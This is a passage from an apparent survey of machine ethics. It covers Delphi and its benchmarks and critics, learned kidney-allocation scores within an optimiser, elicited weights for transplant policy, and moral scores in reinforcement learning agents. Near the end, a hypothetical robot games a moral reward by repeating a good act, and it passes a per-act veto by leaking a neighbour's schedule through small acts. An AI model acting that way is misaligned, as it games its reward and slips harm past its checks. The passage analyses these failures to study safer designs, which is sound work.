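Correcting the rankings could make the model's utilities good enough for ranking two sure outcomes, but they could still be wrong for decisions under risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities come from preferences between gambles, and nobody asked the workers about gambles. As with the kidney scores, the gap between two of the model's utilities depends on how reliably people rank one scenario above the other, not on how much better they think it is.

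### Delphi

Delphi was a much larger attempt to predict everyday moral judgement. A team at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities put it online in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and added comparisons with newer models in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025).

The training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combined about 1.7 million judgements from existing datasets. Around 1.5 million came from Social Chemistry, a collection of rules of thumb about everyday situations, and about 21,000 came from ETHICS. The team turned all the judgements into questions and answers, and made new examples by attaching contexts and intentions to actions. The people who made the judgements were mostly educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

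Delphi was trained in three stages. First, T5, a language model with 11 billion adjustable weights, learned from general text. T5 was then trained on questions about how the world works, which produced a model called UNICORN. Finally, UNICORN was trained on the Norm Bank, which produced Delphi. Given a phrase such as "helping a friend spread fake news", Delphi outputs a short verdict ("it's bad") and a label of good, bad or up to the individual.

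Delphi's best-known result is an accuracy of 92.8% on Norm Bank examples left out of training. To measure this, crowdworkers rated whether each of 1,000 Delphi answers was plausible, with three raters per answer and a majority vote. This test is slightly generous, since an answer can be plausible without matching the original annotator's judgement. The team's automatic scoring was also lenient because it merged "good" with "up to the individual", so a model was not penalised for labelling an act "good" when people merely tolerate it.

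On the same kind of test, GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4% and 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues take the gap between these scores and Delphi's as evidence that general-purpose models have a limited moral sense and need explicit moral teaching, but the figures don't quite support this. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, which were too few to teach it much about morality but enough to show what sort of answer was expected. Delphi had 1.7 million examples from the same source, while GPT-4 had none. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about the language models of late 2026.

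In another of the team's experiments, Delphi reached 86.9% on the automatic measure with only 0.1% of the training data, or roughly 1,700 examples. The full dataset raised this to 93.2%. The result also suggests that the model had most of what it needed to predict these judgements before it was trained on the Norm Bank.

### Unfamiliar kinds of case

The examples in Delphi's main test were new to the model but came from the same collections as its training data. A robot needs to handle kinds of cases that were not in its training data, and success on familiar kinds is weak evidence that it can.

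The team wrote 259 situations to test this, adding details to simple acts to see whether the verdict would change. Ignoring a phone call from your parents is "rude", but ignoring one from parents who abandoned you is "okay". Mowing the lawn late at night is rude unless you live in the middle of nowhere. Delphi beat GPT-3 by 16.1% in accuracy on these situations. When a detail changed people's judgement, Delphi's verdict always changed in the same direction, and by the right amount in 74.5% of cases. This is real generalisation, though the situations were short descriptions of everyday life, written by people who knew the system.

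A more independent test uses the parts of ETHICS that Delphi hadn't trained on. The team fine-tuned Delphi on just 100 examples of each task, and did the same with UNICORN to measure how well the model could do without the Norm Bank. The figures are for the harder test set, with ALBERT's scores after training on the full ETHICS data for comparison.

| Task | Delphi | UNICORN | ALBERT, full training |
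|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 43.3 | 36.3 | 38.2 |
| Deontology | 31.0 | 17.5 | 37.2 |
| Virtue | 18.2 | 14.2 | 37.8 |
| Utilitarianism | 76.0 | 70.2 | 67.4 |
| Commonsense | 69.0 | 57.9 | 59.0 |

Delphi did better than UNICORN on every task, so training on everyday moral judgements helped with other kinds of questions. The commonsense task was only partly new, because Delphi had already been trained on its short scenarios. But the gain was only four points on the virtue task, and UNICORN beat ALBERT on the utilitarianism task without any training on the Norm Bank. General knowledge of language accounts for much of the success, and there was still plenty of room for improvement.

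The public tested Delphi more harshly. Visitors had sent it over four million queries by the time of the revised preprint, and many of them were trying to provoke bad answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it was fairly easy to get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal verdicts from Delphi. It rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children "okay", but spending $15 billion "wasteful". Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that it rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". The website had a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes accepting its terms before they could ask anything.

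We can't calculate an error rate from these examples, because people shared the answers that were funny or shocking. But they show that Delphi's score of 92.8% on the Norm Bank didn't predict how it would behave when strangers chose the questions. The Norm Bank contains few questions about genocide for the greater good, because people rarely need to ask them.

Delphi's knowledge of other cultures was patchy too. It correctly classified greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it called eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there find it offensive. Indian annotators matched 93.9% of the commonsense labels in ETHICS, which gives some idea of how far ordinary people in different countries disagree even about cases chosen for being clear.

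The team then used the public's questions to improve the model. They selected 78,131 queries, many of them about race, gender or other social identities, and had at least three annotators check and correct Delphi's answer to each. They trained a new version, Delphi+, on the corrections. To measure bias, the team combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of these and Delphi+ rejected 0.7%. The errors were most common in statements about poor and homeless people and people from countries such as North Korea.

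### Right answers and right reasons

A model can match people's verdicts in familiar and unfamiliar cases without responding to the considerations that make those verdicts right. This matters for safety because the model will go wrong when the cue it relies on no longer accompanies those considerations.

Researchers can look for the difference by changing one detail at a time and checking whether the verdict changes when the detail matters morally and stays the same when it doesn't. Delphi's results on relevant details, tested with 259 situations, were encouraging. The evidence on irrelevant details is much worse. RoBERTa's utilities changed when a half-full cup was described as half-empty. In the human rights test, adding the word "should" ("poor people should have the right to own property") cut Delphi's errors from 1.3% to 0.2%, or from about 105 statements to about 16. Jiang and colleagues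 suggest that the model had learned both how the world treats poor people and how people think it ought to treat them. That is a reasonable defence, because the version without "should" can be read as a factual claim, but it also means that users who want a moral answer have to know which wording will get one.

Some wrong answers suggest which cue the model relied on. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports the team's admission that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, and that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. Being in a hurry does excuse many small discourtesies, so a model that had learned "haste is an excuse" from those cases would judge them correctly and fail only when the rule at stake exists to prevent deaths.

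A model can have the same fault even when its answers are right. In one of Delphi's published examples, the verdict on drinking coffee is "you shouldn't" both if you're Mormon and if you're pregnant. The first verdict presumably rests on a religious rule and the second on a risk to health. We could test whether a model distinguishes these reasons by adding that a doctor has said a cup a day is harmless. This should change the advice to the pregnant woman but not to the Mormon. Similarly, RoBERTa's utility function favoured pulling a lever so that a train hits one person instead of three (−4.6 against −7.9). The higher score could reflect the number of lives saved, or just the fact that the narrator does something. Reversing the numbers, so that pulling the lever kills three, would separate the two explanations.

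This gives a reason to test models for moral competence and to be wary of tests that only check whether an answer sounds acceptable. A language model trained on a large amount of moral argument can produce a good justification for a verdict even if that justification played no part in reaching it. People may therefore find the justification convincing without learning how the model reached its verdict. A better check treats the justification as a prediction. If a model's justification for calling an act wrong is that nobody consented, adding consent should change its verdict. If the verdict stays the same, it didn't depend on the stated reason. This check is also fairer to models that write clumsily.

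One version of Delphi builds some reasons into the calculation. DelphiHybrid handles "shooting a bear to save your child" as follows:

1. It splits the case into parts ("shooting a bear", "save your child") and generates paraphrases of the whole.
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each of these, and applies hand-written versions of ten moral rules from Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill".
3. It links every pair of verdicts that logically conflict.
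4. It searches for the most consistent set of verdicts and reads the final answer from that set.

In the bear example, Delphi classifies the shooting as negative and saving the child as positive, and the hybrid's final answer is neutral. The hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on morally extreme questions from the public demo and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. It combines theory and learning on a small scale, as Conitzer and colleagues had in mind, but with moral rules in place of game theory. Unlike with Delphi alone, anyone can inspect the graph and see which verdicts produced the result. But many of those verdicts come from Delphi, and the graph doesn't explain why Delphi calls shooting a bear wrong.

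There is strong evidence that models can match people's labels on familiar cases. The evidence on new kinds of case is mixed. Models clearly succeeded on variations of everyday acts, but gave embarrassing answers to some questions from the public. There is little evidence that either ETHICS models or Delphi answered for the right reasons, and some evidence that they often didn't.

### Prediction or prescription

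Talat, Blix and colleagues argued in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) that better scores wouldn't help, because a model of this kind is "unsafe at any accuracy". A first version, *A Word on Machine Ethics*, appeared in November 2021, within weeks of Delphi's release.

Delphi's critics argue that if it worked perfectly, its answers would match the results of polling the same population at the same time. This would contribute to descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about morality, and we could judge it against surveys and other established methods. But Delphi gives answers such as "it's wrong", which are claims about what people ought to do. In the critics' view, moving from poll results to such claims treats the average opinion as the correct one without any argument.

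The average of many people's guesses can be accurate. When a crowd at a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the mean was very close to the truth. Talat and colleagues reply that we can check an ox's weight on a scale but have no such check for morality. They point out that hostility to Roma people is a majority view in some parts of Europe, so a model trained on judgements from those places could learn it. They also think that moral views improve through dissent, as they did over slavery, and that nobody can argue with a trained model, so they call the result "populism without democracy".

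Conitzer and colleagues hoped in 2017 that combining many people's judgements would cancel out individual mistakes. Mistakes cancel only if they are scattered around a right answer, and the critics deny that morality is like that. They must still think some moral views are better than others, since they say that discrimination against Roma people is unethical even where most people support it. They seem to think that we find better views by debating them, and that averaging skips the debate. Even if they are right, averaging may still help with mistakes that nobody would defend on reflection, such as misreading the question.

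Several of the objections are more practical. The Norm Bank mixes moral judgements with advice about health and manners. Drinking soy milk is "bad" if you're allergic to soy, but it isn't immoral. Short phrases also leave out most of the situation, and people have chosen differently when they acted out a dilemma in virtual reality than when they read it. It is also hard to say who is responsible for a model's judgements. A crowdworker can answer for her own judgement, but she doesn't control how a model uses it, and no single person holds the resulting view.

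Jiang and colleagues reply that they built Delphi to predict people's judgements, that releasing the data doesn't endorse it, and that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. They argue that learning from examples leaves less room for the researchers' own values than choosing principles would. They also appeal to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers could find the patterns in many people's judgements of many cases. Rawls later added that theory must work "from both ends", so that principles of justice can correct popular prejudice. Jiang and colleagues say Delphi works from only one end, people's judgements. They also argue that moral disagreement doesn't make the project hopeless, because researchers in law, anthropology and psychology have all found important similarities between people's moral systems.

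The appeal to Rawls is a good reply to the charge of treating the crowd as infallible, but it fits badly with the claim that Delphi merely describes people's moral judgements. In the human rights test, the team assumed that every group should have every right and counted any disagreement as bias. A purely descriptive model should reproduce its judges' prejudices as well as their kindness, so removing the prejudices goes beyond prediction. The team also used Delphi's scores to choose which sentences a story-writing program should keep, so the scores determined what another system did, whatever their intended purpose.

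Delphi's critics overstate their case when they say that providing a moral judgement is normative regardless of context. If Delphi's output were "most of our American annotators would call this rude", it would be no more normative than an opinion poll. But that output would be less useful to a designer who wants a moral decision procedure. She would still need a reason to do what the annotators approve of, so Delphi would be only one input to a decision that somebody else has to justify.

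Talat and colleagues prefer machines that operate within moral guidelines to machines that work out what is moral. They compare the former to seat belts, which protect people without any understanding of ethics. This is good advice where a fixed safeguard is enough, but a household robot may have to decide several times a day whether to repeat a secret. Its designers can leave the choice to chance, write a rule or train a model, and each of these options builds somebody's moral view into the robot.

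### Measuring values without an answer key

Every score so far depends on labels that somebody has declared correct. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no benchmark could measure how ethical an AI system is. They recommend talking about values instead, because values clearly belong to someone, so a researcher who claims to have measured them has to say whose they are. On this view, ETHICS and Delphi's test set are still useful for measuring how much a model agrees with particular groups of English-speaking crowdworkers.

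*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) scores a group of language models against a written "constitution" that describes a system of values. Each model responds to a set of scenarios, and the models then judge one another's responses against the constitution. An algorithm called EigenTrust combines the judgements into one score per model, giving more weight to judges that themselves score well. Nobody supplies correct answers, and changing the constitution changes what the scores measure.

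Such a procedure may not measure anything, since models might just reward responses that resemble their own. The team therefore compared the results with human judgements of the same models and found close agreement. It also ran the method on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that have right answers, and recovered the models' ranking without using those answers. The second check is better evidence that the arithmetic works than that the method works for morality, because models that know more science are probably better at judging science, and there may be no similar link between behaving well and judging well. If all the models in the group share a bias, their consensus will contain it. A high score means that the other models judge a model's responses to fit the constitution, so the choice of constitution still needs a moral defence.

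## What happens when learned judgements are put into an optimiser, as in kidney exchange?

Freedman and colleagues used people's moral judgements to help an algorithm decide which patients get kidneys. They began by asking the public which facts about a patient should count, and ended by simulating who would get a transplant. Few attempts to combine learned judgements with a formal decision method go as far.

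### Kidney exchange as a graph

Many people who need a kidney know a willing donor who is medically incompatible with them. Two such patient-donor pairs can sometimes swap, so that each donor gives a kidney to the other pair's patient. A kidney exchange looks for these swaps among all its registered pairs.

The standard model is a graph with one point for each patient–donor pair. An arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give a kidney to the second pair's patient. A closed loop of arrows, or cycle, represents a possible set of transplants in which every donor gives one kidney and every patient gets one. Exchanges typically limit cycles to two, three or four pairs, because all the operations in a cycle must happen at once so that no donor can back out after his own patient has received a kidney. Many exchanges also use chains, which start with a donor who has no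 patient of her own.

The optimiser has to choose cycles that don't overlap, since nobody can donate two kidneys. If cycles of three or more pairs are allowed, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms from AI research to solve it. A computer makes the decision because the moral choice is part of a search too large for people to do.

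A small example shows where moral judgement comes in.

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | B | A |

Pair 1 can swap with pair 2 or with pair 3. Two patients get kidneys either way, and the third has to wait. An algorithm that only counts transplants scores both swaps equally, so its choice depends on details of the software. Freedman's team wanted to settle such ties using what people think is right.

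### Asking what should count

The team ran two surveys in 2016 and 2017 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In the first, 100 people read about the kidney waiting list. Each then named four patient characteristics that a policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to.

Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. The team set aside anything the US exchange already used, such as medical compatibility, and any category that more people wanted to exclude than include. Age came first, with 80 answers for including it and 10 for excluding it. Aspects of health that people are thought to control, such as diet and drug use, came second (53 and 5), and other health problems unrelated to the kidneys came third (44 and 9). Having dependents came fourth (18 and 5), and the team kept only the top three.

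These figures count what people thought of, which isn't the same as what they would accept. Only nine people proposed criminal records, for example, but more might have agreed if the survey had asked them directly. The instructions gave age as an example characteristic, which probably raised its total. People who mentioned dependents favoured taking them into account by more than three to one, but the team left dependents out because far fewer people had proposed them than any of the top three.

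For the second survey, the team gave each characteristic two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This made eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people judged all 28 pairs, choosing each time which patient should get the only kidney, for a total of 8,092 choices. Half of them saw the two patients in each pair in the reverse order, in case position on the screen affected the answers.

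The team then used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into one score for each kind of patient, with the highest set to 1.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Chosen in | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | heavy | healthy | about 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | heavy | cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
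| 70 | rare | cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | heavy | healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | heavy | cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Age mattered most to the respondents, then drinking, then cancer, but no single characteristic decided everything. The scores imply that about 66% of people would choose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks over a 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has cancer, while 60% would choose a healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily over that same 70-year-old.

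The team also estimated scores from the three characteristics alone. In such a model, each drawback multiplies the score by a fixed factor, so the score for two drawbacks should be the product of the scores for each. But in the published scores for 30-year-olds, heavy drinking alone gets 0.291 and cancer alone gets 0.132, which multiply to 0.038, while the patient with both gets 0.089. If we assign the same eight scores in the order of the table above, every product is correct, so the paper probably assigns several of them to the wrong patients. This doesn't affect the simulations, which used the scores in the table above.

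Those scores don't follow the multiplication rule either, but for a different reason. Multiplying the separate scores for cancer and heavy drinking gives 0.024, while the 30-year-old with both has 0.036. A second drawback lowered the score proportionally less than it would have on its own, which a model with one fixed factor per characteristic can't represent.

### Numbers first, scores second

Valuing each transplant at the recipient's score and maximising the total would be the simplest way to use the scores, but it would have terrible results. The seven lower scores in the table add up to only 0.48, so the optimiser would save one healthy, light-drinking 30-year-old rather than seven other patients, one of each remaining kind. It would even choose that one patient over 361 patients of the lowest-scoring kind.

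None of the respondents had endorsed anything like this. Every question asked them which of two patients should get a single kidney, so nobody had weighed one life against several. Freedman and colleagues therefore thought it inappropriate to use the scores to choose between different numbers of patients, and used them only to break ties between plans that achieve the largest possible number of transplants.

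The algorithm works in two stages. Let *C* be the set of permitted cycles and |*c*| the number of pairs in cycle *c*. The variable *x<sub>c</sub>* is 1 if the optimiser selects *c* and 0 if it doesn't. The first stage finds

$$Q = \max \sum_{c \in C} |c|\,x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c\,:\,v \in c} x_c \le 1 \ \text{ for every pair } v$$

The constraint stops any pair from taking part in more than one cycle. *Q* is the largest number of patients who can get a kidney that day. The second stage keeps the same constraint, adds another, and solves

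$$\max \sum_{c \in C} \Big( \sum_{v \in c} w_{type(v)} \Big) x_c \quad \text{subject to also} \quad \sum_{c \in C} |c|\,x_c \ge Q$$

where *type*(*v*) is the kind of patient in pair *v* and *w* is the score for that kind. The optimiser thus looks only at plans that treat *Q* patients, and chooses the one whose recipients have the highest total score. (Chains need a small adjustment, because the donor who starts one has no patient.)

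In the three-pair example, suppose patient 2 is a 30-year-old who drinks heavily, patient 3 is a 70-year-old who rarely drinks, and neither has had cancer. *Q* is 2. Patient 1 gets a kidney in both plans, so her score doesn't affect the choice. Swapping with pair 2 adds 0.103 and swapping with pair 3 adds 0.070, so the optimiser chooses pair 2.

The scores have no influence when the options differ in how many transplants they allow. Freedman's team gives an example in which one pair could either join a cycle of three or swap with a single other pair. The optimiser always chooses the cycle of three, even if the swap would save a patient with the highest score and the other two patients in the cycle have the lowest.

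Putting numbers strictly first is a form of lexical priority. This caused trouble for the absolute ban on killing because two acts rarely carry exactly the same risk of death. But transplants come in whole numbers, so plans often tie, and the scores are then used to choose between them. An ordinary utility function could produce the same choices. If no run involves more than 1,000 transplants, the function can value each one at 1 plus a two-thousandth of the recipient's score, because all the additions together are then worth less than one extra transplant. The design therefore still maximises a total, but it limits the harm from a badly measured score.

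### What the simulations found

The team tested the algorithm in a simulated exchange. Its population was based on the US exchange where possible and otherwise on the US as a whole. Each day some pairs joined and others left, and the optimiser matched those that remained. Each match had a 50% chance of leading to a transplant, because many real matches fail at the last minute. The team ran 20 simulations of five years each, both with the scores and with an algorithm that broke ties arbitrarily.

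Both algorithms matched about 61.7% of pairs. The totals could have differed, even though each algorithm matched as many pairs as possible every day, because the choice of patients on one day affects who is left to match later. Every kind of patient had about a 62% chance of being matched when the optimiser ignored the scores, but when it used them, it matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones.

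Nearly all of this difference came from pairs with hard-to-match blood types. A patient with type O blood can receive a kidney only from a type O donor, and a type AB donor can give only to a type AB patient. Pairs with such a patient or donor face a shortage of partners, and the scores greatly changed their patients' chances of a match. The optimiser matched the other pairs at high and roughly equal rates whether or not it used the scores.

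A 70-year-old who drinks heavily would therefore hardly be affected by the policy if she had type AB blood, but with type O blood she could lose much of her chance of a transplant. The respondents never saw a blood type and had no opportunity to say whether drinking should count only against patients whose blood type already puts them at a disadvantage. One defence of the result is that nobody needs to choose between two people when there are enough kidneys for both. Freedman and colleagues don't take a position on whether the result is a reason for or against such a policy.

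The team then replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 for the top patient down to 0.993 for the bottom one. The optimiser matched each kind of patient almost as often as before. Other numbers that kept the same order also made little difference.

This makes sense for a tie like the one between pairs 2 and 3, where only the order of the two patients matters. The size of the scores can matter when two plans differ by several patients. Suppose one plan saves the patients ranked first and eighth, and another saves those ranked second and third. With the original scores, the totals are 1.003 and 0.340, so the optimiser chooses the first plan. With the evenly spaced numbers, the totals are 1.993 and 1.997, so it chooses the second. Judging by the simulations, such reversals are too rare to change the overall rates much.

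The result is encouraging for the learning route. Choices under risk usually depend on how much better one outcome is than another, and pairwise judgements measure this badly. When the scores only break ties, a designer mostly needs to get the order right, and people's choices are much better evidence of order than of the size of the differences.

But the result depends on the design. If the optimiser could choose fewer patients in order to favour higher-ranked ones, it would choose one top patient over two bottom ones using the original scores, but the two bottom ones using the evenly spaced numbers. The result also does not show that the order is correct. Adding the scores roughly doubled some patients' chances relative to others', so a mistake in the order would seriously disadvantage the patients it moved down.

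### How much of the method is learned

Freedman and colleagues describe their method as a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up approaches. They think it is hard to justify programming one ethical theory into a computer when ethicists disagree, and they point out that a machine told to minimise harm might kill everybody. They also think that learning from cases alone leaves the verdicts unexplained. In their method, people supply a list of morally relevant features, which the team calls "minimal theory", and the machine learns how much each combination of features counts. The list limits what the machine can learn from and makes the results readable. The team expects the approach to work best in narrow domains where the relevant features are clear.

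This hybrid relies on more moral theory than it seems to. Its rule that a larger number of transplants always comes first affects who lives more than any of the scores do. The researchers imposed this rule, and neither survey asked about it. Most people would probably accept it for a single day's matching, but it is still a substantial moral principle.

The method also differs from what Conitzer and colleagues proposed in 2017, which was to feed the output of a game-theoretic solution concept into a learned model. In the kidney study, the learned scores go into an optimiser, which maximises without representing betrayal or what the parties owe one another. The study therefore shows that learned judgements can work inside a general optimisation method, but it does not test the game-theoretic half of the 2017 proposal.

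The team doesn't recommend using its scores in a real exchange. Online recruits may not represent the public, and a real policy would need to distinguish more than two ages. Respondents should also be able to get expert advice, for instance on the prognosis for someone with skin cancer in remission. Patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff would need a say, although the team doubts that medical training helps much with questions such as whether having small children should count. The team claims that there is no fundamental technical obstacle. This seems right, but it leaves open who has the authority to set the order.

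### What real exchanges do

No kidney exchange appears to have adopted weights elicited from the public. The US national exchange gives every possible match a number of priority points, and its optimiser selects the exchanges with the highest total. Woodbury and Stewart explain in *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points* how a committee and its technical advisers revised the points in 2015. The committee and advisers reran 136 past matching rounds with 24 different sets of points, looking for a set that would help hard-to-match patients.

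The revised points took effect in October 2019. According to OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019), every match gets 100 points. A child gets another 100, someone who has previously donated an organ gets 150, and patients whose immune systems would reject kidneys from nearly all donors get up to 2,000. Drinking habits and an adult's age don't affect the points.

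So the US exchange will accept fewer transplants to favour certain kinds of patient, which Freedman's team had declined to do. One match for a patient in the hardest group is worth at least 2,100 points, more than 20 matches at the basic 100 points each. The committee favoured these patients because they seldom get another chance, and because passing over them lets the pool fill up with people whom nobody can match. Woodbury and Stewart cite a simulation study that predicted this kind of priority would increase the number of matches in the long term. If that is correct, an optimiser that always maximises today's transplants may save fewer people over several years. Freedman's first stage would then need changing even if the only goal were to maximise the number of transplants.

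The committee also considered a more sophisticated system in which priority points could be "learned from the data". It put this off, partly because it would need a way to explain the system's rankings of patients to the public. Even with this system, the committee would have set the goals, and the system would have learned only how to achieve them.

More recent changes show no sign of using surveys either. HRSA, the US federal agency responsible for transplant policy, lists a September 2025 rule change on blood-type matching and the re-evaluation of donors. In the UK, a Kidney Advisory Group produced the living-donor policy that took effect in April 2026, according to the national transplant service (NHSBT, 2026).

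Elicited weights have had more influence on the allocation of lungs from deceased donors. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports that such weights informed the score that now ranks lung patients in the United States. Anyone could take part in the elicitation. Participants saw two characteristics, such as blood type and distance from the donor, and chose which should matter more if all else were equal. The lung score is a weighted sum, so the elicited weights can affect every allocation, unlike those in Freedman's tie-breaker.

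### Asking about patients or asking about outcomes

In later work on kidneys, Freedman (2020) dealt with disagreement between respondents by sampling from a range of weights instead of fixing one set (*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*). Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) questioned people repeatedly over two weeks to see whether each person's answers stayed the same (*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*).

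A language model could be asked instead of surveying people. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave several models the same 28 comparisons and compared their answers with those of the 289 people. Every model agreed with people about the top two and bottom two kinds of patient, but many put light drinking above youth, whereas people did the opposite. With scores from such a model, the optimiser would give the kidney to the 70-year-old in the three-pair example. Because the optimiser's choice depends on the order of the scores, these models, from 2024 and 2025, would have been a poor substitute for the survey.

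Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen-3-14B on 3,960 choices from a similar kidney survey, which raised its accuracy in predicting further choices by the same people from 58% to 77%. A simple decision tree trained on those choices alone reached 78%, so a language model's broader knowledge may add little when researchers have already reduced each patient to three characteristics.

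Zilberstein and colleagues argue that asking people to choose between patients confuses means with ends, because it asks them to help design the allocation mechanism instead of saying what it should achieve. The kidney simulations give this objection some support, because people who chose between two patients couldn't have known that their choices would mainly affect patients with type O blood.

The team therefore asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of the whole US heart transplant system. Six figures described each result, including the years of life gained per donor heart and the transplant rate among patients from poor areas. In one comparison, one option gave 0.7 more years of life per heart and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 95 fewer transplants. To choose, people had to weigh the number of transplants against other goods. The kidney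 scores were used only to break ties because people had not been asked questions like this.

An algorithm chose each question based on the person's earlier answers and needed about 40 questions per person to estimate six weights. The average weight was 0.37 for years of life gained and 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, but only 0.12 for the overall transplant rate. Each person's weights correctly predicted about 76% of their answers to ten further questions. For the 13 people who had explained their choices, the weights predicted 82% of answers correctly. Language models that were also given the explanations predicted at most 79%, or about four fewer of the 130 answers.

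The team then trained an allocation policy to maximise the average person's utility, and tested it in a simulation based on real events from April to December 2019. It scored 0.441, compared with 0.308 for current US policy and 0.466 for an optimiser given future events in advance. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most years of life to gain scored 0.430, achieving more than 90% of the improvement over current policy without the other five weights. Current policy was not designed to maximise the utility of these 26 people, which partly explains its low score. The new policy's results on the separate outcomes are better evidence for it. It beat current policy on five of the six and did worse only on how far the hearts had to travel, so someone with quite different weights could still prefer it.

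Asking about outcomes works only for moral views that the chosen outcomes can represent, a limitation familiar from attempts to consequentialise moral theories. A person may think that nobody should lose their place because of how much they used to drink, whatever effect this has on the totals. The heart survey had no outcome for drinking, so a respondent who held this view couldn't have expressed it in her choices.

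## Can a learned moral model guide an agent that plans and acts over time?

Freedman's optimiser treated each day's kidney matching as a separate problem, but a household robot makes a series of choices, each of which changes what it can do next. AI researchers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns a policy that earns a high total reward. In effect, the agent maximises expected utility, with total reward as the utility. The reward usually measures progress on some task, so the designer has to decide how to include a learned moral model.

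### Reward, penalty or veto

A learned moral model can supply an agent's reward, supply a penalty that reduces some other reward, or rule out acts before the agent chooses. Suppose an owner sends her robot to collect a parcel from a neighbour who is unloading a car. The robot earns more task points for a quicker delivery, and the model gives each act a moral score, which is negative for wrong acts.

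| Act | Task points | Moral score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the parcel and waits | 6 | 0 |
| Walks into the neighbour's house and takes it | 10 | −3 |
| Carries in all her shopping, then asks | 2 | +3 |

If the moral score is the whole reward, the robot carries in the shopping. If the designer subtracts one task point for each moral point below zero, the robot walks in, because walking in is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and asking is worth 6. If a veto rules out every act with a moral score below −2, the robot can't walk in, so it asks for the parcel, because asking earns more task points than carrying in the shopping.

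Doubling the penalty would make walking in worth only 4 points, so the robot would ask. But a large enough task reward outweighs any fixed penalty, as enough lives saved outweighed the surgeon's penalty for killing. The veto holds however large the reward, even if the parcel contains medicine the owner needs within minutes and the moral model's input doesn't include that fact.

Using the moral score as a reward, a veto or a penalty also leads to different behaviour over a series of acts. If the score is the reward, the robot can earn another 3 points by taking the shopping back to the car and carrying it in again. A veto that checks acts one at a time lets the robot read the neighbour's calendar, note when she is away and tell a stranger, if each act scores only −1. Penalties for the three acts would total 3 points. A veto can also let the robot reach a situation where every available act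 is forbidden. Penalties give it a reason to avoid such situations, because they lower the expected reward of the acts that lead there.

Most researchers have tried to guide such agents by changing the reward function. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed work published before January 2024 and listed 22 papers that alter the reward function and eight that alter the policy. Different teams rarely used the same test problems, and they generally compared their methods with agents that had no ethical component. Some of the problems had little moral content, such as a "vegan" version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts counts as wrong.

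### Moral scores in text games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) compared penalties and vetoes in 25 text adventures, games in which the player reads a description of a scene and types a command. Over six months, student annotators went through more than 400,000 lines of source code and marked each morally relevant event with a degree from 1 to 3, such as 2 for theft and 3 for murder. The games' own rewards were a poor moral guide. When human experts played the games through, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

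The team's agent used a small language model to suggest commands and then chose between them by their Q-values, which estimate the total reward that will follow from each act. The moral model was RoBERTa, trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS. It read each command as a short sentence, such as "I take the lamp." Whenever its immorality score *f*(*a*) for an act *a* passed a threshold *τ*, the team subtracted 10 from the Q-value in the current situation *s*:

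$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - 10\cdot\mathbf{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

The last factor is 1 if the score passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. Ten points was enough to rule out practically any act in these games, so the formula works as a veto. For comparison, the team trained agents that lost 0.5 points of reward for each act the model flagged. The team also tried both methods with the annotators' labels in place of RoBERTa's scores. In the table, immorality is the total degree of the agent's harmful acts towards others in one playthrough.

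| Agent | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral model | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty, RoBERTa's scores | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Veto, RoBERTa's scores | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty, annotators' labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Veto, annotators' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
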